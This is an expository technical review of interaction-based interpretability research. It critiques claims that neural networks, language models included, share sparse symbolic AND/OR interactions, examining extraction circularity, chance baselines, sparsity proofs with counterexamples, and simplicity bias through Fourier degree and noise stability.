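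Without another penalty, nothing would limit the smaller effects, and the lists could fill up with redundant entries. Chen and colleagues therefore also penalize the ordinary total absolute effect, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. They also assume that well-trained networks divide their outputs between AND and OR interactions in similar ways. Each network's split consists of a common part and an individual part, and the individual part can't exceed half of that network's average output change.

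Joint extraction found more overlap than separate extraction in all three pairs of networks tested, though its lists of effects were slightly less sparse. The pairs were BERT-base and BERT-large, which classified the sentiment of film reviews; LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, which predicted the next word in SQuAD passages; and ResNet-20 and VGG-16, which separated images of handwritten 3s from other digits. For one example sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest effects after joint extraction and 16 after separate extraction. Effects involving few inputs were more likely to be shared than those involving many.

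LLaMA and OPT shared more of their interactions than the two BERT models did, and joint extraction made less difference to them. LLaMA and Aquila-7B also shared more than the BERT pair. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because larger models are better at removing incorrectly learned interactions. The task could equally explain the difference, since the larger models were predicting words while the BERT models were classifying reviews.

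Chen and colleagues conclude from the similarity between ResNet-20 and VGG-16 that a task probably has a set of "ultimate interactions" to which well-trained networks converge. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim because both classifiers reached 100% accuracy on an easy task, and the units were a few image patches that the researchers had labelled as important.

### Does joint extraction create the agreement?

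Measuring overlap with a method that rewards overlap is circular, and the freedom to split each network's output into AND and OR parts makes this a serious problem. Any table of 1,024 numbers could serve as the AND part of both networks, with the rest of each network's output as its OR part. Both lists of effects would still match their networks exactly, and all of their AND effects would be identical, whatever the networks compute. The penalty on large effects and the cap on individual splits discourage such extreme solutions, but they don't rule out milder versions.

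Suppose network A gives a review 1 point if it contains "great", "fun" or both. Network B gives 1 point for each word. Joint extraction describes them like this:

| | OR effect of the pair | AND effect of the pair | Single-word effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 0 | none |
| Network B | 1 | 1 | none |

The penalty for the largest effects is 2, but it would be 3 if B's list had its two single-word effects instead. So B's list has two pairwise effects, even though B is purely additive, because one of them matches A.

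Both lists are accurate, since each reproduces its network's outputs. Separate extraction can also make networks look less alike than they are, because it may break a tie differently for each network. Joint extraction removes this accidental disagreement. It tests whether two accurate, fairly short lists with a lot in common exist, which is an easier condition to meet than getting the same list from both networks when extracting separately.

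The controls suggested earlier for sparsity would also measure how much overlap joint extraction produces by itself. Researchers could pair a trained network with an untrained one, or with a shuffled copy of its own outputs, and compare their interactions.

Comparing Fourier coefficients requires no split, because each network has only one set of them. Two networks' coefficients determine the correlation between their outputs across all masked inputs, and how much each degree contributes to it. For networks A and B, the correlation is 0.82. Their single-word coefficients have the same signs and proportions, but only A has a nonzero coefficient for the pair. This describes how the two networks differ more naturally than joint extraction does.

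### How much would random lists overlap?

Li and Zhang compared networks before the joint method existed, so their results don't depend on it. They used pairs of networks trained for the same task, some with the same architecture but different initial weights and others with different architectures. For each input, they calculated what fraction of one network's salient effects were also salient in the other. The fraction rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as they raised the first network's salience threshold from 5% to 30% of its largest effect while keeping the second network's at 5%.

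They also drew random lists of the same lengths from all possible sets, and these usually overlapped by less than 5%. The agreement is therefore far above chance if every set is equally likely to be on a list. But this baseline is too easy to beat when salient effects are mostly of low order, as we saw with the dictionary of recurring interactions. Only 175 of the 1,023 sets have one, two or three members. Two random lists of 100 sets would overlap by 57% on average if drawn from those 175, compared with 10% if drawn from all 1,023.

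A fair baseline would therefore draw random lists with the same number of sets at each order as the real lists. Without this baseline, high overlap may only mean that both networks have mostly low-order effects, which is a much less specific similarity than relying on the same combinations of words.

The same problem affects the finding that networks share more at low orders. If two networks each have eight of the ten possible single-unit effects, they would share 80% of them on average by chance. If each has ten of the 210 possible six-unit AND effects, they would share only about 5%. Chance alone would therefore make sharing fall steeply with order, so agreement on a few six-unit effects can be stronger evidence of similarity than agreement on most single-unit effects.

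### Comparing 16 language models

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It compares selected pairs from 16 open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, including several generations of Qwen and LLaMA. The study used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with ten meaningful words per prompt as units.

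For each pair of models, they picked a next token that both ranked highly. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models, on the same list (AND or OR) and with the same sign. The sign requirement makes this definition stricter than Chen and colleagues' definition, but the two effects can still differ greatly in size.

Lou and colleagues cite the joint-extraction paper, but their published algorithm takes one network at a time and minimises that network's total absolute effect. The joint objective therefore did not produce the agreement they report. They may have missed some agreement, because separate extraction has the repeatability problem seen with BERT.

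Each model had 2 to 22 shared interactions per prompt on average, and 58 to 78 that weren't shared. Both ends of the range add up to 80, which suggests lists of about that length. On that assumption, we can work out how many interactions two random lists would share:

| Sets that both lists draw from | Possible AND and OR effects | Expected matches | Expected matches with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
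| All orders | 2,046 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 350 | 18.3 | 9.1 |
| Orders 1 and 2 | 110 | 58.2 | 29.1 |

The last column assumes that positive and negative effects are equally common and unrelated between models. The real lists include high-order effects, so the right chance level lies between the rows and depends on how many effects each list has at each order. The models that share only two interactions are close to the lowest chance level. The count of 22 is well above that level, but we can't tell how far it exceeds a chance level matched for order.

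Lou and colleagues find that shared interactions are much stronger on average than the others, which random matching wouldn't produce. Part of this difference could also come from order, if single words and pairs have the strongest effects and are the most likely to match by chance because there are fewer of them.

### What cancellation does to the percentages

Lou and colleagues' main result is that shared effects accounted for 61% to 77% of the score in the more advanced models. The share was lower in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B. To calculate the share, they summed the shared and non-shared effects separately, then divided the absolute value of the shared sum by the total of the two absolute values.

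A small minority of interactions can account for most of the score because positive and negative effects cancel within each sum before the division. Suppose the shared effects are all positive and add up to 3, while the non-shared ones are +10 and −9. The non-shared sum is 1, so the shared part gets 75%, even though it contains only 3 of the 22 points of absolute effect.

Lou and colleagues interpret the cancellation as a sign that non-shared interactions behave like noise. Their evidence is that shared interactions had a higher *uncancelled ratio*, which is the absolute value of the sum of a group's effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. But a smaller group tends to have a higher ratio by chance, because a few random signs cancel less completely than many. Ten effects of equal size with random signs have an average ratio of about 25%, compared with about 10% for 70 such effects.

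Effects that cancel on the intact prompt may also change the output substantially once we mask a word. If the −9 is an AND effect of five words, masking one of them removes it and may leave most of the +10 in place. The output could then rise sharply, and the shared interactions alone would not predict that rise. It is therefore reasonable to call the remaining interactions noise only if the shared ones also reproduce the outputs on masked prompts.

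The choice of token also makes agreement more likely. Both models rank the chosen token highly, so restoring the masked words will usually raise its score in both, and their strongest effects are more likely to be positive. Agreement on which words raise the score is more informative than agreement on the sign.

Some of the weak models also differ from the strong ones in how they were trained. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, not to continue a text. This difference, rather than weaker ability, may explain their low similarity to text generators. Falcon-7B is a text generator and also scored low, so the link between ability and similarity doesn't depend entirely on BERT and RoBERTa.

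### Could common training data explain the sharing?

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They used tokens to which both models assigned the highest probability, and Lou and colleagues' definition of sharing. Sharing was highest for interactions of one or two units. They drew no strong conclusions about interactions of eight to ten units, of which they found very few.

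They say they followed Chen and colleagues to extract the shared interactions, which implies joint extraction, although they don't say so explicitly. If they did extract them jointly, their percentages have the circularity described above and aren't directly comparable with those of Lou and colleagues. None of these three groups reports a chance level for agreement between models, so Li and Zhang's unmatched random lists are the only such baseline.

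The pairs do avoid one obvious source of similarity. Zhang and colleagues compare DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a Qwen model rather than another Llama model. The distilled model was made by training a Llama model on another model's answers, so it keeps much of what that Llama model had learned. Comparing it with another Llama model would partly compare a model with a further-trained version of itself.

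Even so, different companies train on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, and most include Wikipedia. SQuAD passages and WikiText both come from Wikipedia, so two models may have learned the same sentence and use the same words to predict how it continues. Their shared interactions would then come from shared training text and would not show that models learn the same interactions independently.

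For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues ran a better test of whether networks share interactions because they memorised the same training images. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, into two halves and trained a VGG-16 network on each. Shared interactions still accounted for more than 70% of the strength of single-unit effects and about 33% of the strength of six-unit interactions, which memorising the same photographs can't explain. The six-unit result is also hard to attribute to chance because there are so many possible sets of six units, although the extraction method may have contributed to it.

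However, both halves came from the same dataset, so they shared the same categories and photographic habits. If cows usually stand on grass in the photographs, both networks can learn to rely on grass. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls interactions generalisable when several networks trained for the same task share them. By that definition, the link between cows and grass would count as generalisable even if it failed on photographs of cows on a beach.

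To test whether shared interactions come from the task or the training data, researchers could train networks for the same task on datasets from different sources and compare their interactions on the same inputs. This is harder with language models because their task is to predict the training text itself. Two models trained on separate collections, such as news and fiction, would still both learn grammar and common phrases, but they would be much less likely to memorise the same passage.

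## Do the proofs show that sparse interactions must emerge?

Shared training data could explain why networks agree, but not why their lists of salient interactions are short. The Shanghai group has tried to prove that the lists must be short. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that any network meeting three conditions has relatively few salient AND interactions, whatever its architecture. The algebra is correct, but the conditions also allow networks with hundreds of salient interactions. The bound is small only if positive and negative effects don't cancel too much, which nobody has proved.

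### The three assumptions

Let ū(m) be the average output over all masked inputs with exactly m visible units, minus the output with every unit masked. For n units, the assumptions are:

1. No AND interaction has more than M units, for some M smaller than n.
2. ū(m) never falls as m increases.
3. ū(m) doesn't fall too steeply under masking. For any m' smaller than m, ū(m') is at least (m'/m)^p × ū(m), where p is a positive constant.

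Ren, Gao and colleagues also give a stricter version of the first assumption, in which the network has no nonzero derivatives above order M. The AND effect of a set of units is the sum of the terms in the network's Taylor expansion that contain every unit in the set and no others, so without derivatives above order M there are no AND effects above order M. The stricter version is a strong assumption because it would make the network a polynomial, but the proof doesn't need it. They justify the weaker version by arguing that an AND among 100 units would vanish if any one were masked, and that such a fragile pattern usually comes from overfitting.

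In the third assumption, p is 1 for an additive network, because its average output grows in proportion to m. With ten units and p = 1, one visible unit gives on average at least 10% of the full change in output, while with p = 1.5 the minimum is about 3%.

Some very simple networks break these assumptions. For the phrase "not very good", the average outputs with zero, one, two and three visible words are 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 0. The average falls when the third word becomes visible, even though the network has only three AND effects. A network with a single AND effect between two units breaks the third assumption for every p, because one visible unit alone contributes nothing. The assumptions are therefore not necessary for sparsity, and the proof has to show that they are sufficient.

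### From average outputs to a count

The proof has five steps. C(m,k) stands for the number of ways to choose k units from m.

1. Let A(k) be the sum of all AND effects of order k. A random set of m units contains any particular set of k units with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so ū(m) is the sum of C(m,k)/C(n,k) × A(k) over all orders k. In "not very good", A(1) is 2 and A(2) is −3 + 1 = −2. With two words visible, the average is ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 2 = ⅔.
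2. The second and third assumptions keep ū(m) between 0 and m^p × ū(1).
3. These limits on the averages restrict the order totals. When p is between 1 and 2, the first theorem writes them as A(k) = (λₖ n^(p+δ) + aₖ) × ū(1), where λₖ is between −1 and 1 and aₖ is smaller than n in size. The exponent δ is a correction that makes the first term large enough for every order.
4. Let ηₖ be A(k) divided by the sum of the *absolute* effects of order k, like the uncancelled ratio in the previous section but with a sign. The pairs in "not very good" have effects of −3 and 1, so η₂ is −2/4 = −0.5. Dividing |A(k)| by |ηₖ| gives back the total absolute effect.
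5. Every salient effect has an absolute size of at least the threshold τ. The second theorem concludes that the number of salient effects of order k is at most |A(k)| / (τ|ηₖ|).

If p and δ are small and ηₖ is not, this bound grows like a low power of n, while the number of possible interactions grows like 2^n.

The last two steps hold for any list of numbers, whether or not it came from a trained network. For example, if a list's absolute values add up to 10, at most 20 entries can have an absolute value of 0.5 or above. The theorem can therefore guarantee sparsity only if the assumptions keep A(k) small and ηₖ away from zero.

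They do little for A(k) and nothing for ηₖ. Solving the equations in step 1 gives

A(k) = C(n,k) × Σ (−1)^(k−j) C(k,j) ū(j), summed over j from 0 to k.

For order 5 with ten units, C(n,k) is 252, so a small bend in the sequence of averages can produce a large total. The formula doesn't include ηₖ, because effects that cancel within an order don't change the averages.

Ren, Gao and colleagues treat strong cancellation as a separate case. They acknowledge that the bound is then much higher, but say that the count is still far below C(n,k) if ηₖ is not "exponentially small". This condition excludes the most obvious kind of disorder, effects with random signs, because random signs alone make η shrink exponentially at the middle orders. If all 252 effects of order 5 had equal size and random signs, |η₅| would average about 0.05. For the 184,756 possible effects of order 10 among 20 units, |η₁₀|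 would average about 0.002.

### How the assumptions fare on language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the assumptions on the ten-word SQuAD passages. In 84.5% to 89.9% of passages, depending on the model, the average output never fell, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. I expect falls to be most common in the passages they discarded, so the percentages may be lower for ordinary text.

The remaining passages were fairly sparse too, though with somewhat longer lists. This supports the claim that interactions are sparse, but it weakens the theorem as an explanation, because the theorem doesn't apply to these passages and their lists are still short.

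They also calculated the bound for each input and compared it with the actual count:

| Network | Average bound | Average count | Total absolute effect implied by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 198 | 29 | 9.9 × the largest effect |
| LLaMA-7B | 293 | 51 | 14.7 × the largest effect |
| Aquila-7B | 184 | 30 | 9.2 × the largest effect |
| Small network for TV-news data | 229 | 54 | 22.9 × the largest effect |

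The bounds are well below 1,024, but they are not predictions, because calculating them requires λₖ, δ and ηₖ, which come from the interactions themselves. Someone who knew only that a network met the three assumptions could not have worked out the figure of 198. The exact formula reduces to the total absolute effect divided by the threshold (steps 4 and 5). The last column assumes that the bounds were calculated with this exact formula, and multiplies each bound by the threshold (5% of the largest effect for the language models and 10% for the small network).

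### An OR among nine of the ten units

In these experiments, M was 9 and n was 10, so the first assumption excluded only the set containing all ten words and did not restrict the other 1,023. Even this assumption may not hold, since the difference between the two groups of counts suggested earlier that the ten-word set was salient in about a third of OPT's passages.

Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of the first nine units is visible and 0 otherwise. The tenth unit has no effect. Multiplying out the OR, as in the first section, gives 2^9 − 1 = 511 AND interactions. Each equals +1 if its set has an odd number of units and −1 if it has an even number, so all are salient.

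The network meets all three assumptions:

- Sets that include the tenth unit have no effect, so no AND interaction has more than nine units.
- The average output is 0 with no units visible, 0.9 with one and 1 with two or more, so it never falls.
- The steepest drop is from two visible units to one. The third assumption requires 0.9 ≥ (½)^p, which is true for any p above about 0.15.

All effects of the same order have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and every |ηₖ| is 1.

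The theorem still holds because δ can grow. The order totals are 9, −36, 84, −126, 126, −84, 36, −9 and 1. If p = 1, the largest total, 126, has to equal n^(p+δ) × ū(1) = 10^(1+δ) × 0.9, so δ is 1.15. Without the δ correction, the first term could not exceed 10 × 0.9 = 9. The absolute values of the totals sum to 511, so with a threshold of 0.05 the final bound is 511/0.05 = 10,220 interactions, about ten times as many as exist.

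The theorem limits δ, but the limit involves dividing by λ, a weighted sum of the λₖ. This sum can be close to zero when the order totals alternate in sign. Here it is about 0.002, which allows δ to reach 2.7.

The correction δ also grows with the size of the input. For an OR among 19 of 20 units, δ is about 2.8 and there are 524,287 AND interactions. If δ keeps growing with n, the bound n^(p+δ) is not polynomial.

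*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) restates the result without this. It gives the bound as O(n^ξ/τ) for networks whose outputs are "relatively stable" under masking, where ξ depends on how smooth the network is. The OR network is about as stable as a network can be, since its output is the same on all but two of the 1,024 masked inputs. But adding a unit to the OR doubles the number of AND interactions, so no fixed ξ works for every n.

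A good reply to this example is that a single OR interaction describes the whole network. The usual extraction procedure would find it, because its total absolute size is 1, compared with 511 for the AND description. Ren, Gao and colleagues make a similar point about a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches. They say that such an OR is a single concept, and that the rest of the output is likely to be sparse once the OR is removed.

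I think this supports the claim that the OR network is simple, but it doesn't fix the proof. Both theorems are about AND interactions, and the counts in the table above include only those. Ren, Gao and colleagues also say that a high-order OR breaks their first assumption. That is true if the OR covers more than M units, but an OR among nine units doesn't break the assumption when M is 9.

### The exceptions that Ren, Gao and colleagues list

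They describe several other situations in which interactions are not sparse.

Ren, Gao and colleagues say that random noise in the outputs breaks the first assumption, but with M = 9 it does so only by adding an order-10 effect, the effect of all ten units together. Suppose each visible unit adds 1 to the output, and each of the 1,024 outputs also gets independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. We can remove the order-10 effect by shifting every output by around 0.01. The averages still rise almost steadily and p usually stays below 1.5, so the network meets all three assumptions. Yet by a rough calculation, about two-thirds of its AND effects exceed 5% of the largest one, and no single OR effect can replace them.

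The group's error term could adjust each output by up to 0.4 here, which would hide most of the noise. But the list would then be short because of the extraction procedure, not because of the assumptions. In the theorem, the noise appears as small values of ηₖ, so the bound is high for this network.

**Parity.** If the output is the parity of the visible units, the averages go up and down, which breaks the second assumption. The parity network mentioned earlier classified all 1,000 of its training sequences correctly, and Ren, Gao and colleagues measured its p at between about 9.9 and 19.7. Even with p = 9.9, n^p is about 8 billion, so the theorem puts no limit on a network with only 1,024 possible interactions. This high p is the paper's best evidence that p distinguishes some tasks from others.

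They add that parity isn't a typical classification task because it has no inference patterns. That comes close to excluding the problem by definition. Parity is a very simple rule that can be written with only one Fourier coefficient, but it can't be written as a short list of ANDs.

**Periodic functions.** The example is a network that returns the sine of the sum of its visible inputs. Whether this is an exception depends on the size of the inputs, because restoring a few of them must move the sine through a large part of its cycle. If each input equals x, the size of an order-k effect is at most (2 sin(x/2))^k. When x is 0.1, this limit shrinks by a factor of ten with each extra input, and the network is nearly additive. The limit stops shrinking only when x reaches about 1.05, or one-sixth of a full cycle.

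In an appendix, Ren, Gao and colleagues say they aim to identify conditions that lead to sparsity, not to guarantee it in every network. That aim is reasonable, and more modest than the paper's suggestion that sparse interactions may be universal.

### The 2026 version

The Shanghai group's 2026 paper on the emergence of symbolic patterns replaces the three assumptions with two: the average output must rise as more units become visible, and the rise must be smooth. It sets no limit on the order of interactions, and it covers OR effects as well as AND effects, so an OR among nine units counts as one interaction.

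To define smoothness, the group rescales the output so that it is 0 when every unit is masked and below 1 on the full input. The gain from one extra visible unit is then below 1/n on average. From one added unit to the next, this gain may change by at most c/n, where c is a constant. If c is 1, the gain can fall from 1/n to 0 in a single step, so the criterion rules out sudden jumps in the output but still allows sharp bends.

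The group next finds the least total effect that could produce a given sequence of averages. For each order, it adds up all AND effects and, separately, all OR effects. It then finds the smallest sum of absolute values, T, that these totals can have while reproducing every average to within a tolerance ε. The bound on the number of salient interactions is T/(ηε), where η again measures how much remains after cancellation.

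If we ignore the tolerance, T is 1 when the average rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and larger when it follows an S-shaped curve. For example, a network that outputs 1 when at least two of three units are visible has averages of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Its three pairs each have an AND effect of 1 and the triple has an effect of −2, so the order totals are 3 and −2, and T is 5. The smoothness criterion limits curves like this because the gain jumps from 0 to 1 in one step.

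The group estimated T by simulation rather than deriving a general formula. For each combination of n, c and ε, it drew 10,000 random sequences that met both criteria and reported the value of T that 95% of them stayed below. This shows what is typical of random sequences, but it doesn't guarantee the same for every network that meets the criteria, and real networks don't draw their averages at random. With ten units, we could instead calculate T for each real input from its 11 averages.

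The cancellation is also measured rather than derived. For language models, η averaged 0.376 and was above 0.1 on 96.6% of inputs. For image classifiers, it averaged 0.247 and was above 0.1 on 86.9%. These figures limit how strong the bound can be. On an input with a typical output change, ε is 2% of that change and the order totals must add up to at least 98% of it, so T is at least 0.98. With the average values of η, the bound is at least 130 interactions for language models and 198 for image classifiers, out of about 2,000 possible. If η is 0.1, it is at least 490. The measured number of interactions averaged between about 10 and 79.

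A moderate η may be a result of short lists. Ten orders and two types of effect make 20 order totals. If a list has 80 effects of equal size, four for each total, random signs alone would give an average η of 0.375. With 1,000 effects, 50 for each total, the average would be around 0.11. The measured η is therefore about what we would expect from a short list with no special pattern of signs, so it can't independently explain why the list is short.

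η must also be calculated from the order totals that add up to T, because the extracted list can have larger totals. Suppose 30 units each add 1 to the output, and ten separate pairs of other units each subtract 1 through an OR effect. This list has 40 effects, with order totals of 30 and −10. But ten single-unit effects and ten pairwise AND effects, all of size 1, would give the same averages, so T is only about 20. Calculating η from the extracted list would give 1 and, with a threshold just below 1, an "upper bound" of about 20, half the true count. Dividing T by the list's total absolute effect gives η = 0.5 and a correct bound of about 40. But T then cancels out of the formula, leaving the total absolute effect divided by the threshold, as in the earlier theorem.

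### What the two criteria cannot distinguish

The shuffling control suggested earlier shows a gap in both versions. It moves outputs only between masked inputs with the same number of visible units, so the average output for each number stays the same. The shuffled table therefore meets the 2026 criteria exactly as well as the original network and has the same T.

If the criteria were enough to produce sparsity, the shuffled table would have to be sparse too. If it isn't, the explanation must lie in the cancellation, which the criteria don't constrain. Ten units give only 11 averages, which can't determine how the 1,024 outputs are arranged.

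Here is how the parts of the argument stand:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The averages determine the total AND effect of each order | Proved for any function |
| The number of salient effects is at most the total absolute effect divided by the threshold | Proved for any list |
| There is no AND effect above order M | Assumed; with M = 9 and n = 10, it excludes one set |
| The average output rises with more visible units, without changing too abruptly | Assumed; true of most inputs tested |
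| Positive and negative effects don't almost cancel | Measured after extracting the interactions |
| Sparse interactions must emerge in well-trained networks | Not proved |

The theorems also can't support the conclusion that sparsity comes from the task rather than the architecture. Ren, Gao and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't refer to the architecture, but it doesn't refer to the task either, since all three assumptions are about the network's outputs on masked inputs. Architecture and training could be why those outputs rise smoothly, or why their effects don't cancel out as random numbers would.

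## Are neural networks biased towards low-degree functions?

The Shanghai group's proofs assume that a network's output changes smoothly under masking, but they don't show whether the architecture, the training or the task makes it smooth. Other researchers have studied the architecture and the training directly, asking which functions a network tends to compute before training and which it learns most easily. Much of this work uses Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs take only two values, so it can use the same Fourier expansion as the Berkeley group.

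### Drawing a network at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) took a small network with seven binary inputs, one binary output and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. (A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.) They drew all the weights at random, recorded the network's output for each of the 128 possible inputs, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

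Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If all 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) Boolean functions of seven inputs were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. A function's probability was roughly proportional to 1/rank, and the fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their strings of 128 outputs.

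Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory. It implies that if random weights produce some functions more often than others, the more frequent functions must be simple. The bound doesn't prove that the frequencies differ. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove that they do for a very simple network in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. Their perceptron adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1 and outputs 1 if the total is positive. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number t of input combinations for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

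The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and treats only their signs as random. Let N be the set of inputs with negative weights. If we swap 0 and 1 for the inputs in N, the perceptron outputs 1 exactly when the inputs set to 1 have a larger total weight size than the inputs in N. So t is the number of subsets of inputs with a larger total than N. Barring ties, the 2^n subsets have different totals, so each choice of N gives a different t. Every choice of signs is equally likely, so every t is too.

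With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128. All the functions that output 1 for exactly half of the input combinations together also have a probability of 1/128. Individual lopsided functions are therefore much more likely than individual balanced ones. Mingard and colleagues also prove that adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias when the layers are infinitely wide.

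But a lopsided function can have a high degree. If a function of seven inputs is 1 for only one of the 128 possible input combinations and 0 for the rest, its 128 Fourier coefficients all have the same size. An approximation that uses only the constant, the single inputs and the pairs would have an R² of only 0.22, because it would include 28 of the 127 non-constant coefficients.

### One variance for each degree

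Yang and Salman (2019) connect the experiment to degree in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*. They consider fully connected networks with infinitely wide hidden layers and inputs of +1 or −1. When the weights are random, a network's outputs on different inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The covariance between the outputs on two inputs, called the *kernel*, depends only on how many entries of the two inputs agree.

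Flipping the same entry in both inputs doesn't change how many entries agree, so it leaves the distribution of random networks unchanged. But it reverses the sign of every Fourier coefficient whose set contains that entry. If an entry belongs to only one of two sets, the covariance of their coefficients must therefore equal its own negative, so it is zero. Reordering the entries also leaves the distribution unchanged, so the coefficients of all sets of size k have the same variance. This variance is the kernel's *eigenvalue* for degree k, written μₖ.

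A related kernel describes training. If a very wide network trains on all possible inputs with a squared-error loss, each step multiplies the remaining error in a degree-k coefficient by 1 − 2αμₖ, where α is the learning rate. Suppose each step removes 10% of the error at degree 1, and μ₃ is a hundredth of μ₁. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the error remains at degree 1 and about 95% at degree 3.

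With n inputs, the eigenvalue μₖ is roughly proportional to 1/n^k, so it falls quickly with k when n is large. With 100 inputs, the coefficient of a given pair has around a hundredth of the variance of a single input's coefficient, apart from a constant factor. But the number of sets of size k grows roughly as n^k, so the total variance at each degree hardly depends on n. The bias is therefore against individual high-degree coefficients, and not necessarily against high degrees as a whole.

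### When the bias disappears

Yang and Salman prove that the eigenvalues never rise from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. They call this a weak simplicity bias because the eigenvalues can be equal.

They repeated the random-weights experiment with 10,000 draws and compared ReLU with erf, a smooth S-shaped activation function. With ReLU, one function made up more than 10% of the draws. With erf and large weights, no function appeared twice. In a 32-layer erf network with large weights and no bias terms, the even eigenvalues are zero and the odd ones are all equal. For seven inputs, this puts 55% of the variance at degree 3 and 11% at degree 1, because there are 35 sets of three inputs but only seven single inputs.

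The ReLU result is also less relevant to interactions than it sounds. In one of the ReLU settings, the constant term accounted for more than 80% of the variance, so a typical random network there gives nearly the same output for every input. R² excludes the constant term, so a large one doesn't help a few interactions reach a high R².

The loss of bias can make networks generalise worse. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained ten-layer networks with tanh, another S-shaped activation, on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple target functions, networks that started with large weights generalised much worse than networks that started with small ones. Some bias remained even with the largest weights, where the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as an average function. The paper measures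 simplicity by compressibility, not degree. *Neural Redshift* (2024), which uses several measures, similarly finds that each architecture favours a particular level of complexity, and that ReLUs happen to set that level low.

### Sensitivity measures the average degree

Calculating every Fourier coefficient of a function with 100 inputs would take far too long, but the function's *average sensitivity* is easy to estimate. For a function with outputs of +1 and −1, this is the number of inputs that change the output when flipped individually, averaged over all possible settings of the inputs. The parity of n inputs has the highest possible average sensitivity, n, because flipping any input changes the output.

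Average sensitivity is also an average degree. Changing input i reverses the sign of every parity that includes i and leaves the others alone. The output therefore changes by twice the sum of the Fourier terms that include i. Different parities are uncorrelated, so if we square half of this change and average it over all inputs, we get

Infᵢ = Σ F(S)², summed over all sets S that contain i.

This is called the *influence* of input i. Adding up the influences of all inputs counts each set once for each of its members:

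total influence = Σ |S| F(S)², summed over all sets S.

For outputs of +1 and −1, half the change is either 0 or 1 in size, so total influence equals average sensitivity. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so total influence is also the average degree of the terms, weighted by their squared coefficients.

When a value function can output any real number, we can divide its total influence by its variance to get the average degree of its non-constant terms. In the "not very good" example, the total influence is 2.125 and the variance is 1.5, so the average degree is about 1.4.

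A low average degree limits the weight at high degrees. If the average is 3, degrees of 15 and above can hold at most 3/15, or 20%, of the weight, because any more would raise the average above 3.

### Transformers and sensitive functions

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared the sensitivity of transformers with that of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. Sensitivity is the share of single-input changes that change the output, and it is about half for a Boolean function picked at random. When the researchers drew the weights from a wide range, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to have low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights that people use in practice, both had low sensitivity, though it was still lower in transformers.

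They then trained both types of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training, but transformers ended up much less sensitive than LSTMs, even though both fitted every label. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the task can't explain why transformers were less sensitive. The architecture therefore affects at least the average degree, although the Shanghai group attributes sparsity to the task and not the architecture.

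When the labels followed a rule that used only a few of the inputs, transformers learned it almost perfectly even with 10% of the labels wrong. LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and generalised badly.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) summarise two later papers in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*. According to their summary, Hahn and Rofin (2024) showed that transformers struggle to learn sensitive functions such as parity, though they can represent them. Parity has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, so the difficulty comes from its high degree, not from a long description. Vasudeva and colleagues (2024) used average sensitivity to track *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise after a long period without progress, and extended the measure beyond Boolean inputs.

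### Noise stability

Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity is a poor measure for language models because it changes one input at a time and doesn't extend naturally to real-valued inputs. They prefer *noise stability*, which disturbs all inputs at once. In the Boolean version, we keep each input with probability ρ and otherwise redraw it at random, then average the product of the outputs before and after. A parity of k inputs contributes only if all k survive, so

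noise stability = Σ ρ^|S| F(S)², summed over all sets S.

If a function keeps a share 1 − δ of its total weight under this noise, the share at degree k or above is at most δ/(1 − ρ^k). This limit is often tighter than the one from average sensitivity, because a few terms of very high degree can raise the average a lot. Suppose 99% of the weight is at degree 1 and 1% is at degree 200. The average degree is then 2.99, which limits the weight at degree 15 or above to 20%, while noise stability with ρ = 0.95 limits it to 11%.

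Haris and colleagues calculated both limits for four language models with inputs of 256 tokens:

| Model | Limit from noise stability | Limit from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

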